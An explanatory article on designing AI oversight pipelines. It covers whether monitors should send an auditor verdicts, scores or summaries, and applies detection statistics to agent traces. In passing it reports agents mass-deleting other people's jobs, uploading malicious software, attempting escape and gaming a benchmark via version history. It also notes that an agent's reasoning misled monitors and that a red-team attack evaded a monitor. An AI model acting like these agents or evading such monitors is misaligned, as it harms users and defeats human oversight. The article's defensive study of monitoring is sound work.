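# What AI monitors should report to a central auditor: verdicts, scores or summaries

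## Monitors, the auditor and the mathematics of evidence

AI monitoring means using one AI model or program to check what another one did. Companies let AI agents write code, run experiments and operate computer systems for hours at a time. Each run leaves a *trace*, a record of the agent's messages and actions and, where available, its reasoning. A *monitor* reads traces and reports on them. An *auditor*, which may be a person, a team or another machine, uses the reports to decide whether to investigate, stop the agent or do nothing.

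Large developers have several monitors and millions of traces, too many for the auditor to read in full, so someone has to decide whether each monitor should report a yes or no, a number, a paragraph, or the whole record. Engineers designing radar networks faced much the same problem around 1980. Their theory, called *decentralized detection*, gives exact answers under stated assumptions, and much of the difficulty in applying it to AI is finding out whether those assumptions hold.

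### How companies monitor their own agents

According to Jotautaitė's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), AI companies oversee the agents they run internally mainly with monitors built from their own models. Most of this monitoring is *offline*, which means the monitor reads the trace after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual process. Monitors flag suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers then read the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response. GovAI knows of only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about their monitoring.

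By March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its strongest models, then GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The more severe cases reach a human reviewer within 30 minutes. OpenAI also runs several monitors, some of them older models, over the same trace.

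Anthropic has published more detail in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, which describes two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only what the agent wrote and flags 1.2% of the traffic it covers. The other also reads the agent's prompts and flags 1%. A second stage removes common kinds of false positive, including 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags. Software summarizes the remaining flags, and researchers then read on the order of 50 trajectories (which Anthropic calls traces) a week.

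Anthropic's monitoring had expanded by the summer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outsider's reading of the company's second risk report, says that one monitor used a newer model and that sampling rates ranged from 100% of some coding-agent traffic to 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced offline monitoring for most other internal uses of its frontier agents, and a real-time classifier for test environments that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a human. People were still reading about 50 traces a week.

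That number is tiny compared with the supply of transcripts. Anthropic later searched its archives for models that had reached the open internet. A simple first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then examined more closely. At 50 a week, human readers would need some 3,500 years to read those 9.2 million. Even a single incident can produce more text than a team of people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, studied a hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them.

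Outsiders know little about how well these chains work from end to end. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions) but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The closest thing to an end-to-end figure in Anthropic's April update comes from a test in which staff inserted five transcripts into one day's traffic and four reached the end of the chain.

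### From a verdict to the full trace

A monitor's report can have any of four levels of detail. The least detailed is a *verdict*, which is either flag or no flag and so carries at most one bit of information. A *score* grades the suspicion, for instance from 1 to 10, and a ten-point scale carries at most 3.3 bits. A *summary* describes what the trace contains, in words or structured fields. The most detailed report is the full trace, which loses no information but may take a person days to read.

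When an agent deletes a batch of jobs on a shared computing cluster, a monitor could send the auditor the verdict "flag" or a score, perhaps 6 out of 10. In a summary, it could report that the agent deleted 40 jobs, that 35 belonged to other people, and that the agent treated all of them as its own in its reasoning. The auditor would need the trace to check that last point against the agent's exact words and the commands it ran.

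Mythos Preview twice mass-deleted cluster jobs by mistake, and according to Anthropic's April update the monitors flagged both incidents. Neither reached the researchers through the pipeline, probably because the second stage prioritised more serious kinds of risk. The monitors' verdicts were correct but contained too little information for the later stages to handle them well.

More detailed reports take longer to read, and they don't fix every fault, because anything short of the full trace depends on the monitor having interpreted what it read correctly. When Anthropic replayed a serious incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, its newer offline monitors missed it because the agent's reasoning had led the monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated. A longer report from the same monitor might well have repeated the mistake.

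Anthropic's pipeline uses all the types of report in turn, with flags at the start, summaries in the middle and whole traces for the few cases that reach a researcher. Designers therefore have to choose which report to use at each point, and that depends on how much evidence the auditor loses by stopping at a less detailed one. Working this out requires a way to measure evidence.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and the two kinds of error

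A monitor that issues verdicts can err by flagging a good trace (a false alarm) or by letting a bad one through (a miss). Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good traces it flags, and its *detection rate* is the share of bad traces it flags. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

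According to Anthropic's April figures, the prompt-reading monitor flagged 87% of the bad transcripts in an internal test set padded with 200,000 tokens of harmless text. It flags 1% of ordinary internal traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so 1% is a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate. The 87% figure is specific to that test set, and a METR staff member's best attack strategy got past the same monitor almost every time.

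How much a flag should worry the auditor depends on how common misbehaviour is. Nobody knows that rate, so suppose 1 trace in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 traces, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 87 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The auditor receives 1,086 flags, and 8% of them are for bad traces.

Odds make the same sum shorter. The *prior odds*, before any report arrives, are 1 to 999. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the agent misbehaved than if it did not. For a flag it is 0.87 divided by 0.01, or 87. Bayes' rule, which is a theorem of probability, then reads:

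posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

That gives odds of 87 to 999, the same 8%. The absence of a flag is also evidence, because the monitor leaves 13% of bad traces and 99% of good ones unflagged. The likelihood ratio of "no flag" is therefore about 0.13, which cuts the odds that a trace is bad to roughly an eighth of what they were.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the theory uses log-likelihood ratios almost throughout. In natural logarithms, even odds are zero and the prior odds are −6.9. A flag adds 4.5 and a silence subtracts 2.0. One flag brings the total to −2.4. A second flag, from another monitor with the same error rates, would bring it to +2.0, a probability of 88%. If the second monitor stayed silent instead, the total would be −4.5 and the probability about 1%.

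Adding up evidence in this way requires *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether the agent misbehaved, one monitor's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Two monitors that each flag 1% of good traces would then both flag 1 good trace in 10,000. But if the same harmless oddities mislead both monitors, half of one monitor's false alarms might also be false alarms of the other. Both would then flag 1 good trace in 200, and the probability of misbehaviour after two flags would fall from 88% to 13%, even if their detections remained independent. This is an obvious concern when monitors are built on the same model.

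Whether to investigate depends on both the posterior odds and the relative harm of the two possible errors. If missing an act of sabotage is 50 times as harmful as a wasted investigation, the auditor should investigate whenever the odds of sabotage exceed 1 to 50, and a single flag is enough. If it is only 5 times as harmful, the odds must exceed 1 to 5, and a single flag isn't enough. When nobody can estimate the prior, statisticians use the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets the highest false-alarm rate the auditor can accept and then maximizes the detection rate within that limit.

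A detection rate applies only to the traces a monitor reads. According to the blog account of the August report, the cyber incidents that raised Anthropic's misalignment rating occurred in a kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a perfect monitor that needed to read one particular exchange would have a 1 in 500 chance of seeing it, whatever form its report took.

### The classical model

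Decentralized detection grew out of a 1981 paper by Tenney and Sandell. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, trace its early motive to distributed radar. Moving data between sites was expensive, so designers had each radar compress its observations locally and send only a short message to a *fusion center*, which made the final decision. In AI monitoring, sending data is cheap, but the system has to ration reviewers' attention.

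The general form of the model appears in Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*. With monitors in place of sensors and the auditor in place of the fusion center, it has these parts:

- One hidden truth, which takes one of M values with known prior probabilities. In the simplest case M is 2, and the agent either misbehaved or did not.
- N monitors, each with its own observation. The designer knows how probable every combination of observations is under each possible truth.
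- A set of D messages. Each monitor has a fixed rule, a *quantizer*, that maps whatever it observed to one of them.
- A *fusion rule*, by which the auditor turns the N messages, plus any observation of its own, into a decision.

The designer chooses all the quantizers and the fusion rule together to minimize the expected loss. In the most common version, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the probability of error. Setting D to 2 gives verdicts, and setting it to 10 gives a ten-point score. A summary in words is also, in principle, a message from a finite set, but the set is so large that the mathematics is of little direct use in designing one.

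Once the quantizers are fixed, the auditor faces an ordinary statistical problem. For two hypotheses, it can provably minimize the probability of error by computing the likelihood ratio of the messages received and comparing it with a threshold that depends on the prior odds. Deciding what each monitor should send is harder, and Chamberland and Veeravalli call it the crux of the problem. The best rule for one monitor depends on the rules of the others and on how the auditor combines their messages.

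Tsitsiklis points out that the messages most useful to the auditor may be very poor guesses about the agent when taken singly, so a monitor's message is not necessarily its own best guess. For example, if the auditor acts only when every monitor flags, each monitor should flag liberally, even though many of its flags would be poor guesses on their own.

Tsitsiklis notes that the strongest results require conditional independence. This holds when sensors look for a known signal and each has its own unrelated noise, but it fails when the noise is shared or the signal is unknown. An auditor of AI agents usually faces an unknown signal, since misbehaviour might be sabotage, credential theft or a careless deletion. Subtle sabotage is hard for every monitor to detect, so their misses tend to coincide even if nothing else connects them. Without conditional independence, finding the optimal rules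 quickly becomes computationally intractable.

The model differs from current practice in two other ways. In the model, the designer knows the probabilities exactly, whereas a company must estimate them from test sets like Anthropic's. In the basic model, every monitor also reports once, in parallel, while Anthropic's monitors partly work in sequence. The prompt-reading monitor rechecks whatever the first monitor flags.

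### A running example

A small example can put numbers on most of the choices a designer faces. Suppose each monitor's evidence about a trace can be summarised by a single number x. This number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 if the agent behaved well and 1 if it misbehaved. The monitors are independent given how the agent behaved, and misbehaviour and good behaviour are equally likely beforehand. Apart from a shift of the scale, this is an example from Chamberland and Veeravalli, whose two signals, m and −m, are one standard deviation apart when m is half the standard deviation of the noise.

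Dividing one bell curve by the other gives a likelihood ratio of e^(x − ½), so the log-likelihood ratio is x − ½, a straight line.

| Evidence x | Log-likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 82% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 92% |

An auditor with one monitor does best by acting when x is above ½, and is then wrong 30.9% of the time, equally often in each direction. If the monitor reports only whether x is above ½, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 whether x was 0.6 or 3, so the auditor can't tell a marginal case from a clear one.

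When N monitors all send their exact x, the auditor adds up the N log-likelihood ratios. The total has a mean of N/2 for a bad trace and −N/2 for a good one, with a standard deviation of √N in both cases. The probability of error is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of −√N/2, which is 15.9% for four monitors, 6.7% for nine and 2.3% for sixteen. Compressed reports can at best match these error rates, and any increase above them is due to compression.

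These results come from a model, and two of its simplifications matter. First, its equal priors are far from realistic. If 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, the auditor starts at log-odds of −6.9. Each monitor adds only ½ on average when the trace is bad, so a typical bad trace needs about 14 monitors to reach even odds. Second, the model's monitors are deliberately weak. If Anthropic's 87% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate came from two bell curves of equal width, the curves would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. But the same company's monitor caught only 32% of attacks on a harder benchmark that surrounded them with long stretches of harmless text, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 at the same false-alarm rate. Against the best human-designed attack strategy, it caught about 0%, so the gap nearly disappears.

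## Settling what the auditor has to find out

A designer should settle what the auditor has to find out before choosing a type of report, because a report that is complete for one job can be nearly useless for another. In the running example, several monitors read the same trace and the auditor decides what to do about it. Auditors of AI agents often have a different job. If each monitor reads different traces, the auditor may have to choose which traces a person should look at. Or the auditor may want to know whether a few agents in a large fleet are misbehaving, without having to decide what to do about any particular trace.

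### Several monitors reading one trace

In the classical model, the auditor asks a yes-or-no question about one trace. A short proof shows that each monitor only needs to send one number, its likelihood ratio, rather than everything it saw.

Write y₁ to y_N for what the N monitors saw. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by

P(y₁, …, y_N | bad) / P(y₁, …, y_N | good)

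If the evidence is conditionally independent, the top and the bottom of this fraction each split into a product with one factor per monitor. That gives

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_N

where L₁ is the first monitor's likelihood ratio, and so on. The expected loss from each possible action depends on the evidence only through the posterior odds. The best action is therefore the same whether the auditor receives all the evidence or only the N ratios. Statisticians call such a compressed version of the evidence a *sufficient statistic*, because it loses nothing for the question asked.

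This is a theorem, and it holds for any prior odds and any losses because neither appears in the ratios, so an auditor can revise both after the monitors have reported. Tsitsiklis points out that a sensor has to compute these likelihoods anyway to choose the best short message, so sending the fuller report takes about as much computing as sending a verdict.

Suppose again that 1 trace in 1,000 is bad and that a miss is 50 times as harmful as a wasted investigation. The auditor should then investigate whenever the combined likelihood ratio exceeds 20. Three monitors read a trace and report ratios of 6, 0.5 and 9. The product is 27, so the auditor investigates. If each monitor had instead compared its own ratio with 20 and sent only a verdict, none would have flagged the trace. Verdicts would work better if the thresholds were chosen for combining them, but in general still not as well as ratios.

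The proof rests on several conditions, and AI monitoring strains most of them:

- Everyone agrees on the question beforehand, and it has two possible answers. A likelihood ratio for sabotage is little help to an auditor who later asks about stolen credentials.
- The monitors' evidence is conditionally independent. Otherwise the product is wrong, and the auditor can't correct it without knowing how the evidence overlaps, which the separate ratios don't reveal.
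- Each monitor knows how probable its evidence is under both answers. A language model that rates a trace 7 out of 10 has not calculated this.
- The ratio arrives unrounded. Squeezing it onto a ten-point scale usually throws something away.
- The auditor only has to decide. One who must also justify the decision to the team whose agent was stopped, or who doubts that the monitor understood the trace, needs to see the evidence.

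### Several kinds of misbehaviour

A "yes" to "Did the agent misbehave?" can cover very different things. If the possibilities are good behaviour, sabotage and credential theft, the auditor has three hypotheses to compare, and one ratio is no longer enough. The sufficient statistic is now the *likelihood vector*, which lists how probable the monitor's evidence is under each hypothesis. Only the proportions between these probabilities matter, so with M hypotheses a monitor has to send M − 1 numbers. Here it would send one ratio for sabotage against good behaviour and another for theft against good behaviour. The proof is the same as before, with a posterior probability for each hypothesis in place of the odds.

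If a monitor averages its two ratios and reports a single one for "bad", it can mislead the auditor. Suppose sabotage and theft are equally common, and a monitor finds evidence that is ten times as probable under sabotage as under good behaviour, but only a tenth as probable under theft. Its averaged ratio is about 5. If a second monitor finds the same pattern, it also reports about 5, and the auditor multiplies the two to get about 25. The correct figure is about 50, because the ratios for sabotage multiply to 100, those for theft multiply to almost nothing, and the average of the two products is about 50.

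Suppose instead that the second monitor's evidence points to theft and away from sabotage. Its average is still 5, and the auditor still gets 25. But the ratios for sabotage are now 10 and 0.1, which multiply to 1, and the ratios for theft also multiply to 1, so the combined evidence doesn't favour misbehaviour at all. The monitors report the same averages in both cases, even though the true strength of the evidence differs by a factor of 50.

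The figures are invented, but the cause is general. The monitors' evidence is independent once we know which kind of misbehaviour took place, but not if we know only that the agent was bad, because a sign of sabotage in one monitor's evidence then makes a sign of sabotage in the other's more likely. A monitor that reports only "bad" leaves out the information the auditor would need to allow for this dependence.

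The kind of misbehaviour also determines the response. Someone has to revoke stolen credentials and revert sabotaged code, and some kinds can wait.

When monitors can send only short messages, the best rule for choosing a message still uses the likelihood vector. Tsitsiklis shows that, under conditional independence, this rule divides the space of possible vectors into regions with flat boundaries, one for each message. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, also by Tsitsiklis, shows that as the number of identical sensors grows, it becomes optimal to split them into M(M − 1)/2 groups, each with its own rule, where M is the number of hypotheses. This equals the number of pairs of hypotheses, so distinguishing good behaviour and three kinds of misbehaviour would need six groups. The theorem is about idealized sensors, but it gives some support for running several copies of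 a monitor with different instructions instead of asking every copy for a general opinion.

Even a full likelihood vector covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to list, so a monitor that finds another kind cannot report it in the vector.

### Choosing which traces to review

When each monitor reads a different trace, the auditor has no reports to combine. In the example above, the auditor wants to review every trace with a likelihood ratio over 20. If the monitor makes that comparison itself and sends only the result, the auditor will review the same traces as if the monitor had sent the ratio. A verdict is enough here because the auditor only has to decide whether to review each trace, and that decision depends on one monitor's evidence.

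This works only if the monitor's threshold is the one the auditor would have used. Suppose the auditor concludes from an incident that 1 trace in 100 is bad, not 1 in 1,000. The right threshold falls from 20 to 2. Last week's unflagged traces may include some with a ratio of 15 and others with a ratio of 0.01, and the auditor cannot tell them apart.

A more common difficulty is that people can review only a fixed number of transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read 50. If the auditor received only 100,000 identical flags, it could only choose the 50 at random. In practice, later filters and summaries narrow the choice.

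The expected number of bad traces among those reviewed is the sum of their posterior probabilities of being bad. To find as many as possible, the auditor should therefore review the 50 traces with the highest probabilities, which requires a score to rank them by.

The ranking can greatly affect how many bad traces the auditor finds. In this example, the auditor can review ten of 10,000 traces, 20 of which are bad. The model is the same as in the running example, except that the monitor is better, with evidence that has a mean of 2.58 for bad traces instead of 1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would flag about 112 traces, 12 of them bad. Ten picked at random from those 112 would include about one bad trace, while the ten with the highest scores would include nearly five.

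A verdict could come close to this if someone set its threshold at about 3.3, where ten flags are expected. But the number of flags would vary by three or so from one batch to the next, so on some days the auditor would have too few to fill the review places, and on others it would have to choose arbitrarily among too many. Someone would also have to reset the threshold whenever the number of traces or reviewers changed.

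For ranking, a score only has to put the traces in the right order. If one monitor scores every trace and the prior odds are the same for each, any score that rises with the likelihood ratio does this. With several monitors, the scores also need a common scale, or traces from the monitor that tends to give the highest scores will fill most of the places. A ten-point scale helps only if it separates the traces near the cut-off. If 3,000 traces get a 10, the auditor still has to choose among them at random to fill the 50 places.

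Ranking by probability also assumes that all misbehaviour is equally harmful. If sabotage is 50 times as harmful as a careless deletion, a trace with a 2% chance of sabotage should rank above one with a 20% chance of careless deletion. To rank traces this way, the auditor needs a separate figure for each kind of misbehaviour, so it needs the likelihood vector here too.

### A few bad agents in a large fleet

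As of August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to Pistillo and colleagues. An auditor might reasonably ask whether any of them are misbehaving, even if the evidence against each one is too weak to justify a review. If the answer is yes, the auditor has reason to read more traces or to restrict what all the agents can do.

Averages are a poor way to answer this. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which covers agents in fields such as audit and finance, warns that aggregate metrics mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and hide rare, severe failures. In the model, for example, if 20 agents in a fleet of 10,000 are misbehaving and their scores are shifted up by 2.58 standard deviations, the fleet's average score rises by only half of its own standard deviation, which is well within the range of chance.

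Statisticians call the problem *sparse mixture detection*. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, test whether all n scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 or a small fraction of them come from one with a higher mean. One of their motivating cases is detecting a biological attack early, when a few places report slightly more of some symptom than usual but no single place looks alarming.

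Their method starts from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level and is delighted, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the excess in standard deviations:

√n × (share flagged − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here α is the false-alarm rate of each test. The psychologist's value is −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more is a sign that the tests, taken together, show a real effect.

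An auditor can treat a fleet of agents in the same way. These are the figures for 10,000 agents, 20 of them misbehaving with a shift of 2.58:

| False-alarm rate | Flags expected if no agent misbehaves | Flags expected if 20 do | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 111.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 16.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The loosest threshold, 1%, catches 12 of the 20 bad agents, but the number of false flags typically varies by 10 in either direction, which is enough to hide them. The strictest catches only two or three, but it produces an average of just one false flag. If the auditor raises the alarm at four or more flags, the strictest threshold gives a false alarm about 2% of the time and detects the problem 47% of the time. At the same 2% risk of a false alarm, the loosest threshold detects it only 20% of the time.

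Verdicts fixed at a 1% threshold, close to the rates at which Anthropic's monitors were flagging traffic in April, would therefore leave out much of the information in the monitor's scores. An auditor with the scores can apply all three thresholds to the same data.

Picking the best threshold in advance is hard, because it depends on how many agents are misbehaving and how much misbehavior raises their scores. Setting it at 2.58, the typical score of a bad agent, yields an excess of only 1.4. Donoho and Jin prove that, in large samples, the most informative threshold is higher than the typical bad score. For weak signals, it is twice the shift between good and bad agents' scores. Good agents score that high much less often than bad agents, though even bad agents rarely do.

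*Higher criticism*, as Donoho and Jin developed it, avoids having to guess. The auditor first converts each score into a p-value, the probability that a good agent would score at least as high. The next step is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and calculate, for the i-th smallest,

√n × (i/n − p) / √(p(1 − p))

The higher criticism statistic is the largest value of Tukey's formula across thresholds, usually taken over the smaller half of the p-values.

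Donoho and Jin's main theorem concerns the *detection boundary*, the smallest shift that any method can detect when n is very large. In terms of k bad agents among n, their formula becomes

smallest detectable shift = √(ln(n/k²)), if k is between n^¼ and n^½

smallest detectable shift = √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln k), if k is smaller than n^¼

Above the boundary, the error probabilities of higher criticism fall to zero as n grows, even though the auditor doesn't know the number of bad agents or the size of the shift. The error probabilities of a likelihood ratio test also fall to zero, but the auditor has to know both values to run it. Below the boundary, every method fails. For 20 bad agents in 10,000, the boundary is at a shift of about 1.8, so a shift of 2.58 is well above it.

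The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. Trying every threshold also makes a high score more likely to occur by chance, so the auditor has to demand more than Tukey's 2. Donoho and Jin (2015) ran simulations to find the right cutoff in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. With 5,000 to 25,000 tests, a more stable version of the statistic, which ignores p-values below 1/n, has to exceed about 3.2 to keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The best expected excess in the table is 2.5. Exceeding 3.2 at the 0.01% threshold would take five flags, which has only a 28% chance of happening under the model. The other thresholds raise the chance of detection, but a fleet of 10,000 is small enough that higher criticism would miss the 20 bad agents quite often.

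A larger fleet helps a great deal, because the excess grows with the square root of its size if the share of bad agents stays the same. With 30,000 agents, of which 60 are bad, the three figures in the table become 2.1, 3.3 and 4.4. In their 2004 simulation, Donoho and Jin used a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04. Their 2015 review repeats the simulation with a shift of 2, and the values of the statistic with and without the bad cases are well separated.

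Pooling weak evidence stops being useful when bad cases are extremely rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search of Anthropic's archives found four incidents, including one from January that nobody had discovered until August. If each incident showed up in only one transcript, the detection boundary would be at a shift of about 4.7. When an archive of that size has fewer than about 150 bad transcripts, the second formula applies, and higher criticism has no advantage, in the limit, over looking at the highest score. At least one bad case then has to stand out by itself, so the auditor again has to choose which traces to review.

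### Applying the fleet test to real monitors

Higher criticism requires the auditor to know the distribution of scores for good cases, as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) makes clear, but not how many bad cases there are or what they look like. For AI monitors this is probably the hardest requirement to meet. If a change in the agents' work raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.12%, the auditor would see as many extra flags as 20 misbehaving agents would produce. The 0.01% threshold is less sensitive to such changes, since the rate would have to rise about three and a half times to have the same effect. But measuring a rate of 0.01% to within about 10% takes a million traces known to be good, and the auditor can't assume that all ordinary traffic is good.

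A genetics example in Donoho and Jin's review shows how much can depend on this. They applied higher criticism to 3,571 genes from leukemia patients and got a score of 6.1. If the unaffected genes follow a normal distribution, the probability of a score that high by chance is about 1 in 20,000. When they estimated the chance distribution by shuffling the data instead, the probability was about 1 in 100. Both results suggest a real effect, but the probabilities differ by a factor of 200.

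The basic method also assumes that the scores are independent of each other. According to the same review, applying it directly to strongly correlated scores can give unsatisfactory results, although a modified version can benefit from the correlations when they are known. Agents in a company's fleet often run on the same model and do similar work, and the same monitor may score all of them, so one harmless new tool could raise thousands of scores on the same day.

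The normal distribution matters less. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that higher criticism reaches the detection boundary in many other settings, but that it is unclear whether anyone can adapt it to do so when each case comes with several numbers, as it would for an auditor who receives likelihood vectors. Some misbehaviour appears only when someone compares groups of traces, so scores assigned to one trace at a time may miss it. For example, *Hodoscope* (2026) compared groups of traces and caught agents recovering a benchmark's answers from its version history.

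A positive result doesn't identify the bad agents. Donoho and Jin recommend the method for signals so rare and weak that it is more reasonable to ask whether any exist than to try to find them all. In the example, two or three of the 20 bad agents would be among those flagged at the strictest threshold, and the rest would remain hidden. But the auditor would have grounds to raise the prior odds for every trace in the fleet, which lowers the likelihood ratio needed to justify a review. The auditor can apply the new threshold to the traces already on file if the monitors sent scores, but someone has to run the monitors again if they sent only verdicts.

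## Turning monitor outputs into comparable evidence

Real monitors don't produce the likelihood ratios that the auditor received in the earlier examples. One language model might rate a trace 7 out of 10 and another might rate it 4 on the same evidence. Asking for a probability doesn't solve this. The monitor in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gives each transcript a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the transcript deserves a flag, but METR doesn't assume this number is an accurate probability. It runs the monitor on innocent runs, in which the agent did only its assigned task, and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of them.

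This calibrates a single threshold using only good traces. Counting how often each score occurs among good traces and among bad traces gives a likelihood ratio for every score.

### Converting scores by counting

The conversion has five steps:

1. Collect traces that someone has reliably labelled good or bad, as similar as possible to those the monitor will read in practice.
2. Run the monitor on them, with the same model and prompt as in practice.
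3. For each score, divide its share among the bad traces by its share among the good ones.
4. Smooth the ratios, because small counts make them erratic.
5. Check the result on fresh traces that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose a team has labelled 2,000 good traces and 50 bad ones, and the monitor scores them like this (the counts are invented):

| Score | Good traces | Bad traces | Likelihood ratio | 95% interval | Smoothed ratio |
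|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,500 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 3–4 | 360 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 0.79 |
| 5–6 | 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.2 to 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 7–8 | 32 | 15 | 19 | 11 to 32 | 17 |
| 9–10 | 8 | 12 | 60 | 26 to 140 | 80 |

The monitor gave a score of 7 or 8 to 30% of the bad traces and 1.6% of the good ones, a likelihood ratio of about 19. If 7 of the bad traces and 20 of the good ones scored exactly 7, a score of 7 out of 10 from this monitor has a likelihood ratio of 14.

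The intervals come from a standard approximation. If b of B bad traces and g of G good traces received a score, the standard error of the log-likelihood ratio is

√(1/b − 1/B + 1/g − 1/G)

For a score of exactly 7, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 6 to 32. The auditor in the earlier example needed a ratio of 20 to justify an investigation, so these data don't show whether a score of 7 is enough by itself.

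Bad traces are usually the scarce ones. With only 10 bad traces, 3 of them scoring 7 or 8, the interval for that band would widen to between 7 and 51. Ten times as many good traces would narrow it only to between 7 and 49. At the very top of the scale, though, good traces are scarce too. If none of the 2,000 good traces had scored 10, the formula would give an infinite ratio for that score, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15%. If 10% of bad traces score 10, a ratio of about 67 (10% divided by 0.15%) would be safer.

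Wrong labels also distort the ratio most in the top band. Suppose 1% of the traces labelled good, or 20 traces, contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed. About 5 of them would score 9 or 10, making up more than half of the 8 "good" traces in the top band. With correct labels, the ratio there would be about 150 instead of 60. Error rates of this size are realistic. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts, and METR expects about 6% of the labels in one part of it to be wrong.

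The same dataset provides a likelihood ratio measured on real monitors. Given the agents' reasoning where it was available, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 16 to 18. That is an average over all flagged runs, so a run that only just crossed the threshold would be weaker evidence.

Two methods are commonly used for the smoothing step. *Logistic regression* assumes that each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.2 in the example. It needs little data, but is inaccurate if the true relationship isn't close to that shape. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor's 5s have a ratio of 4.3, based on 7 bad traces, and its 6s have a ratio of 3.4, based on 3. The drop is probably due to chance, and isotonic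 regression removes it by merging the two scores and giving both a ratio of 4.0. This method is more flexible, but with few bad cases it produces large, unreliable steps between scores.

The output of a logistic regression can mislead because it includes the base rate of the labelled set. In the example, the regression gives a trace in the 7–8 band a 30% probability of being bad, but only because the team collected 1 bad trace for every 40 good ones. To get the likelihood ratio of 17, the designer has to divide the predicted odds by 1/40. If 1 trace in 1,000 is bad in practice, the probability that a trace in this band is bad is 1.7%.

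The final check matters because designers tend to adjust a monitor until it does well on the data they have. A common measure of how well a monitor separates bad traces from good ones is *AUROC*, the probability that a random bad trace scores higher than a random good one. The best monitor in *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* had an AUROC of 99.3% on the traces used to develop it and 93.9% on a separate test set. Half of the traces were bad, which is unrealistic but would not distort a conversion, since each share is calculated within its own group. Storf (2026) found that monitors chosen on synthetic data still detected useful signs of scheming in more realistic settings, but that tuning them beyond a simple comparison of prompts led to overfitting.

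### How differently models score the same trace

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows why each monitor needs its own conversion. In July 2026, the company compared 16 language models on 2,904 traces of coding agents. It started from real coding sessions, some collected internally and some from a public dataset, and had a language model insert a failure into each. The failures were of five kinds:

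- exposed credentials
- exposed personal data
- ignored instructions
- deletions that the user hadn't authorized
- a broad category of other safety and security problems

A filter removed traces that looked implausible. Each monitor received the full trace and a rubric for the relevant kind of failure, but no information about what the inserted failure was or where to find it. It then rated severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

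Apollo Research gives three reasons for using scores instead of verdicts. Scores are more informative for someone looking for the worst traces in a large finished batch. They also let a monitor's user, rather than its builder, set the threshold. Finally, they provide a finer signal for training a monitor, which then doesn't need retraining when the threshold changes.

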